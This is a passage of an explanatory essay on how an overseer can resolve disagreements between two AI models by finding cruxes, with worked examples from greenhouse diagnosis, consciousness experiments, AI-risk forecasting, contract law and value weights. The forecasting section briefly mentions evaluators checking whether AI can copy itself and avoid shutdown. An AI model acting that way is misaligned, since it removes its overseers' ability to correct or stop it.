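| Experimental science | Possible for predictions, seldom for steps | An experiment (days to years) | Seldom fully | Fact, and what counts as a fair test | Outcomes measured in a survey and single projects, costs inferred |
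| Forecasting | Possible for conditional forecasts | Wait for the event (often years) | Weakly in the one dispute studied | Fact about the future | Measured in one project |
| Law | Possible for readings of a text | Find the clause (minutes) or get a ruling (months or years) | Often strongly | Mostly definition | Inferred |
| Questions of value | Possible if both sides state their weights | None: someone with authority decides | Varies | Value | Inferred |

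A dispute can move from one row to another. The hospital's exchange-rate dispute began as one of fact, but when model B cited the delivery-date rate, it became a dispute about what the hospital had asked for.

### Choosing an experiment

An overseer can compare rival scientific hypotheses by looking for the experiment on which their predictions differ most, since the hypotheses rarely share a series of steps to compare.

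Suppose the leaves of tomato plants in a greenhouse are turning yellow. Model A's explanation is a lack of nitrogen in the soil, and model B's is a fungus in the roots. Before any test, the overseer considers the two equally likely. Each model states how likely a "yes" would be if its own explanation were right.

| Test | Chance of "yes" if nitrogen is lacking | Chance of "yes" if a fungus is the cause | Expected information | Cost |
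|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait a week. Are more leaves yellow? | 95% | 90% | 0.01 bits | €0 |
| Fertilise one bed. Are the new leaves green? | 90% | 20% | 0.40 bits | €20 |
| Send roots to a laboratory. Do they contain the fungus? | 40% | 98% | 0.34 bits | €200 |

Expected information is the same quantity as the value of information used to score cruxes in prediction markets. If $a$ and $b$ are the two chances of a "yes", and the explanations start out equally likely, it is

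$$H\!\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right) - \frac{H(a)+H(b)}{2},$$

where $H$ again measures uncertainty in bits. For the fertiliser test, this gives $H(0.55) - \frac{1}{2}\big(H(0.9)+H(0.2)\big) \approx 0.993 - 0.595 \approx 0.40$.

More leaves would almost certainly turn yellow within a week, but both models' explanations predict this, so the overseer would learn almost nothing by waiting. The laboratory test checks for the fungus directly, but many plants in this greenhouse carry it without harm, so finding it would raise the probability of model B's explanation only to 71%. The fertiliser test is slightly more informative and costs a tenth as much.

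The probability that nitrogen was lacking rises from 50% to 82% if the new leaves are green, and falls to 11% if they are not. Either result leaves real doubt. A second bed with green leaves would raise the 82% to 95%, but only if the two results are independent, which they may not be if the beds share soil.

The calculation assumes that one of the two explanations is right. If the real cause is overwatering, the new leaves will probably stay yellow, and the overseer will put 89% on a fungus that isn't the cause. The overseer can guard against this by asking what other explanations would predict for each test.

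Doctors can choose between diagnoses in the same way, although the most informative test may be too dangerous for the patient. If an overseer has written down the probabilities in advance, the result changes the odds by a known amount, regardless of what the losing model outputs afterwards.

Scientists who disagree sometimes design such an experiment together in an adversarial collaboration. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, used language models to prepare one. People who look at a display of faces tend to overestimate the share that belongs to a minority. Two groups of psychologists disagreed about whether the overestimate is larger when that group is also a minority in the viewer's own community.

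The team used language models to extract the competing claims, identify the central disagreements, and draft experiments. The researchers then refined the drafts and preregistered two experiments, recording their plans before collecting data. The experiments varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnicity of the viewers' communities. The overestimate was larger when the two minorities matched. After seeing the results, the two groups became closer in their confidence in the key hypotheses.

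The experiments varied exactly the factor in dispute, which may be why the results shifted people's views. Mellers and colleagues didn't run the same collaboration without AI, so their study doesn't show that the models caused the shift.

### Two theories of consciousness

Disputes about a whole theory are harder to settle. In 2018, scientists who later called themselves the Cogitate Consortium began planning a test of two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience.

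According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when a network of brain areas, especially the prefrontal cortex at the front, amplifies the information and broadcasts it widely. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the network responsible is probably mainly at the back of the brain.

Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan for the test in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Their co-authors included Stanislas Dehaene, the leading proponent of the workspace theory, and Giulio Tononi, who developed integrated information theory. The proponents and a group of neutral researchers had agreed on the predictions, what would count as passing or failing, and how to interpret each outcome.

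*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes an experiment with 256 people. Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, while watching for particular targets. Neutral teams measured brain activity using fMRI, which tracks blood flow, in 120 people and MEG, which records magnetic fields outside the head, in 102. For the other 34, who were epilepsy patients, they used electrodes already inside the skull.

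| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about what a person sees? | At the back; the front adds nothing | The front holds it too | Both areas showed whether the image was a face or an object. The back clearly showed which way a face was turned; the front showed this only weakly, and only in MEG |
| What happens while the image stays visible? | The back stays active throughout | The front responds when the image appears and again when it disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration. None of 655 at the front showed both responses at the predicted times |
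| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout | The front and the areas that recognise faces or objects, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither theory. A second, exploratory measure gave some support to the workspace theory |

The main problem for the workspace theory is that the expected response at the front of the brain was missing when the image disappeared. Weak equipment probably doesn't explain this, because many electrodes at the front detected a response when the same images appeared, and some electrodes elsewhere detected a response when they disappeared. The main problem for integrated information theory is the lack of lasting synchronisation at the back of the brain. Limited measurements could more easily explain this result, since only 12 electrodes were in the relevant early visual areas, compared with 472 at the front.

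Integrated information theory passed the duration test, but the rule was lenient because the prediction had to hold for only one feature of the image. Only 8 of the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces stayed active in the predicted way.

Ferrante and colleagues gave no verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. The two camps had agreed on individual predictions, but nobody had a formal method for combining a pass on one with a failure on another, or for combining results from different types of recording. An overseer who agrees only on separate tests can also end up with mixed results and no formal way to combine them.

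The experiment also didn't directly test the theories' central claims. Ferrante and colleagues explain that these claims are mathematical or computational and hard to test directly, so the experiment tested proposals about where and how the brain carries out what they describe. Because a theorist can change such a proposal and keep the theory, the tested points were not cruxes for the theories.

The proponents' responses fit this. Proponents of integrated information theory said the results supported their overall claim, and suggested that the missing synchronisation might occur at lower frequencies or that the electrodes might have been too sparse to detect it. Proponents of the workspace theory published their own interpretation of the same data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later review.

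Scientists outside the two camps also joined the dispute. The New York Times (2025) reports that in an open letter in September 2023, 124 experts called integrated information theory pseudoscience and argued that the experiment hadn't tested the theory's fundamental claims. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact". Joel Snyder, a psychologist who stood by the criticism, said that other theories could have produced the same predictions, which was also the problem in the example of the overwatered tomatoes.

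Part of this argument is about what makes a theory scientific, and more brain recordings won't settle that. Similarly, mathematicians in the abc dispute found the disputed step but had no test that both sides would accept.

Follow-up work addresses some of the weaknesses. The human study had no recordings of single brain cells, which animal experiments could supply. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the same theories in monkeys and mice. According to *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, another project, Intrepid, has the theories' leaders register their predictions and then uses a Bayesian method to compare the theories across experiments. This method is close to the calculation for the tomatoes and would supply the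 missing rule for combining results, but it can't make anyone regard a prediction as central to a theory.

Adversarial collaborations seldom end with one side giving in. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and the rest said it was complicated. Five thought their opponents hadn't moved enough, and nobody thought the results favored the other side. Even so, 27 of the 29 would take part in another collaboration, and most rated the work better than their other research.

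These scholars had all completed or nearly completed a project, and people whose collaborations collapsed would probably be less positive. Isch and colleagues argue that many theories in social science hold only under some conditions, so researchers can rarely choose between them with a single experiment. The useful result is then often a description of when each theory holds. An overseer with two conflicting models could similarly ask each model to name the conditions under which the other would be right.

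### Forecasts about AI risk

An overseer can't wait until 2100 to check a forecast about that year, so the crux has to be a question whose answer will be known much sooner.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a search for such questions in April and May 2023. The project included 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts in the field, while the 11 "skeptics" were two experts and nine superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions.

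Over eight weeks, the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They read, argued and proposed cruxes, most of which would resolve by 2030. The skeptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Some of that drop owed little to the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts gave the growing public and political attention to AI risk as the reason.

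Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a skeptic and a concerned participant by about 5% in the median pair, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48.

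An invented example shows why it is so hard to do better.

| | Skeptic | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find the dangerous ability | 10% | 40% |
| Risk of catastrophe if they find it | 5.5% | 40% |
| Risk of catastrophe if they don't | 0.5% | 15% |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 1% | 25% |

The two forecasts are now 24 points apart. If evaluators find the ability, both forecasts rise and the gap widens to 34.5 points. If they don't, the gap shrinks to 14.5. The concerned participant therefore expects a gap of 22.5 points on average, and the skeptic expects 16.5.

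Now suppose that both gave the finding the same probability, $q$. Write $c_1$ and $c_0$ for the concerned participant's risk with and without the finding, and $s_1$ and $s_0$ for the skeptic's. The expected gap would be

$$q(c_1-s_1) + (1-q)(c_0-s_0) = \big[q c_1+(1-q)c_0\big] - \big[q s_1+(1-q)s_0\big],$$

which is simply the current gap, because each person's present forecast is already the average of their two conditional forecasts. The answer to a question can be expected to bring two forecasters together only if they disagree about what the answer will be.

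The two groups agreed on some questions that seemed likely to divide them. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Near-term economic effects, though often argued about, didn't seem to be a strong crux either. The questions that mattered most to the concerned group were mostly about research into controlling AI, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

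The 5% is an average over possible answers, so the actual effect could be larger or go in the other direction. It also comes from one small group whose views were unusually far apart. But it suggests that an overseer shouldn't expect one near-term event to settle a long-range forecast.

Changing the question narrowed the gap much more than debating it did. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the next thousand years, and included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing and which bad outcomes counted. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. An overseer who compares only the two original numbers would miss how close the groups were on the broader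 question.

### What does a contract mean?

In law, two models can agree on every event and still disagree about what a word means. Suppose a hospital's contract lets it return a scanner for a full refund within 60 days of "delivery." The scanner reached the loading dock on March 1, engineers finished installing it on April 10, and the hospital sent it back on May 20. Model A concludes that the supplier owes a refund, and Model B disagrees.

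The models agree on all three dates. Model B counts 80 days from arrival at the loading dock, and model A counts 40 days from installation. Their disagreement depends on whether "delivery" includes installation, which no measurement can answer. Only a court can give a binding answer, and a ruling might take a year.

Narrowing still helps, because a lawyer can study the word "delivery" instead of the whole file. Searching the contract for other uses of the word takes a few minutes. If another clause starts the guarantee "on installation", whoever wrote the contract probably meant something different by "delivery", which supports model B's interpretation but doesn't prove it.

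The lawyer can also forecast whether the hospital would win in court. If the refund is €60,000 and the lawyer gives the hospital a 30% chance of winning, the claim is worth about €18,000 before legal fees. The hospital can then decide whether to sue without knowing what "delivery" means. For its next purchase, it can define the word in the contract, or return any unwanted machine within 60 days of its arrival at the dock, which meets the deadline under either reading.

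The narrowed question may leave out something that neither model mentioned, such as a law on commercial sales that might override the clause. The lawyer therefore needs to ask what else could decide the case before concentrating on one word.

### Choosing between values

Questions of value can also come down to one number that no check can determine. Suppose a health authority can put its last scanner in a city, where it would prevent ten deaths a year, or in a remote district with poor medical care, where it would prevent eight. Both models accept these invented figures, but model A recommends the city and model B recommends the district.

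Let $w$ be the weight of preventing a death in the district, where preventing one in the city has a weight of 1. The district is the better choice if

$$8w > 10, \quad \text{or} \quad w > 1.25.$$

Model A uses a weight of 1 because it counts every death equally. Model B uses 1.5 because it gives priority to people who have had the worst care. The authority's board only has to decide whether the weight should be above 1.25.

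The calculation also shows which research would be a waste of money. Suppose a study could refine the estimate for the district, and everyone expects it to find between seven and nine deaths. The threshold would then lie between 1.11 and 1.43. Model A's weight is below that range and model B's is above it, so no result between seven and nine deaths would change either recommendation. If the study might find 11 deaths, it could be worth paying for, because both models would then choose the district.

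Without this step, the board might accept model A's report and not realize that doing so was a moral choice. The study of podcast opinions about AI found that people often leave such choices unstated. The board can also check whether it has used a similar weight before. If it already pays extra to keep clinics open in remote areas, it has a reason to use a weight above 1 here, or to explain why this case is different.

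A single weight can make a moral question look simpler than it is. Some board members may believe the district has a right to a minimum level of care, no matter how many deaths the scanner would prevent elsewhere. They would reject the formula itself, and the board would have to settle that disagreement before choosing a weight.

### Many small differences

Some disputes have no single crux. Suppose the hospital's two estimates use the same exchange rate but differ on ten items, with estimate B €50,000 higher on each. Estimate A still comes to €2.25 million and estimate B to €2.75 million, and the budget is €2.5 million. Settling any one item in favor of estimate A lowers estimate B's total only to €2.7 million. The purchase exceeds the budget only if estimate B is right about at least six of the items.

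Checking a random sample works well here, as it does for any argument that a single error can't overturn, but looking for the most important item is pointless. The overseer picks four items at random and spends 20 minutes on each. If estimate A is right about all four, the purchase very probably fits the budget, because the chance of that result would be only 1 in 210 if estimate B were right about six of the ten items. If one of the four checks favored estimate B, the evidence would be much weaker and the overseer should check more items, because a result at least that favorable to estimate A would occur about 12% of the time even if estimate B were right about six.

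Many small differences can also have one cause. If the ten items were unrelated, the chance that all ten differences would point the same way would be 1 in 512. An overseer who sees this should ask what the items have in common. If model B used a newer price list throughout, for example, finding out which list applies would settle all ten differences.

The common cause may be much harder to check than a price list. In the forecasting project, the skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. Differences like these can affect dozens of forecasts, and no single event would show which way of thinking is better.

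Past accuracy provides some evidence of which model is right. An overseer can compare the two models on earlier questions of the same kind whose answers are now known, and trust the more accurate one more. The Forecasting Research Institute will be able to do this for its two groups in 2030, when most of its questions resolve. The institute leaves open how strongly success on those questions would support a group's forecasts for 2100.

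The overseer may also be able to act without settling the dispute. If the hospital's costs rise in proportion to the number of machines, each machine costs €56,250 under estimate A and €68,750 under estimate B. The hospital could order 36 machines, which would fit the budget under either estimate, and ask the supplier for an option to buy four more once the first bills arrive.
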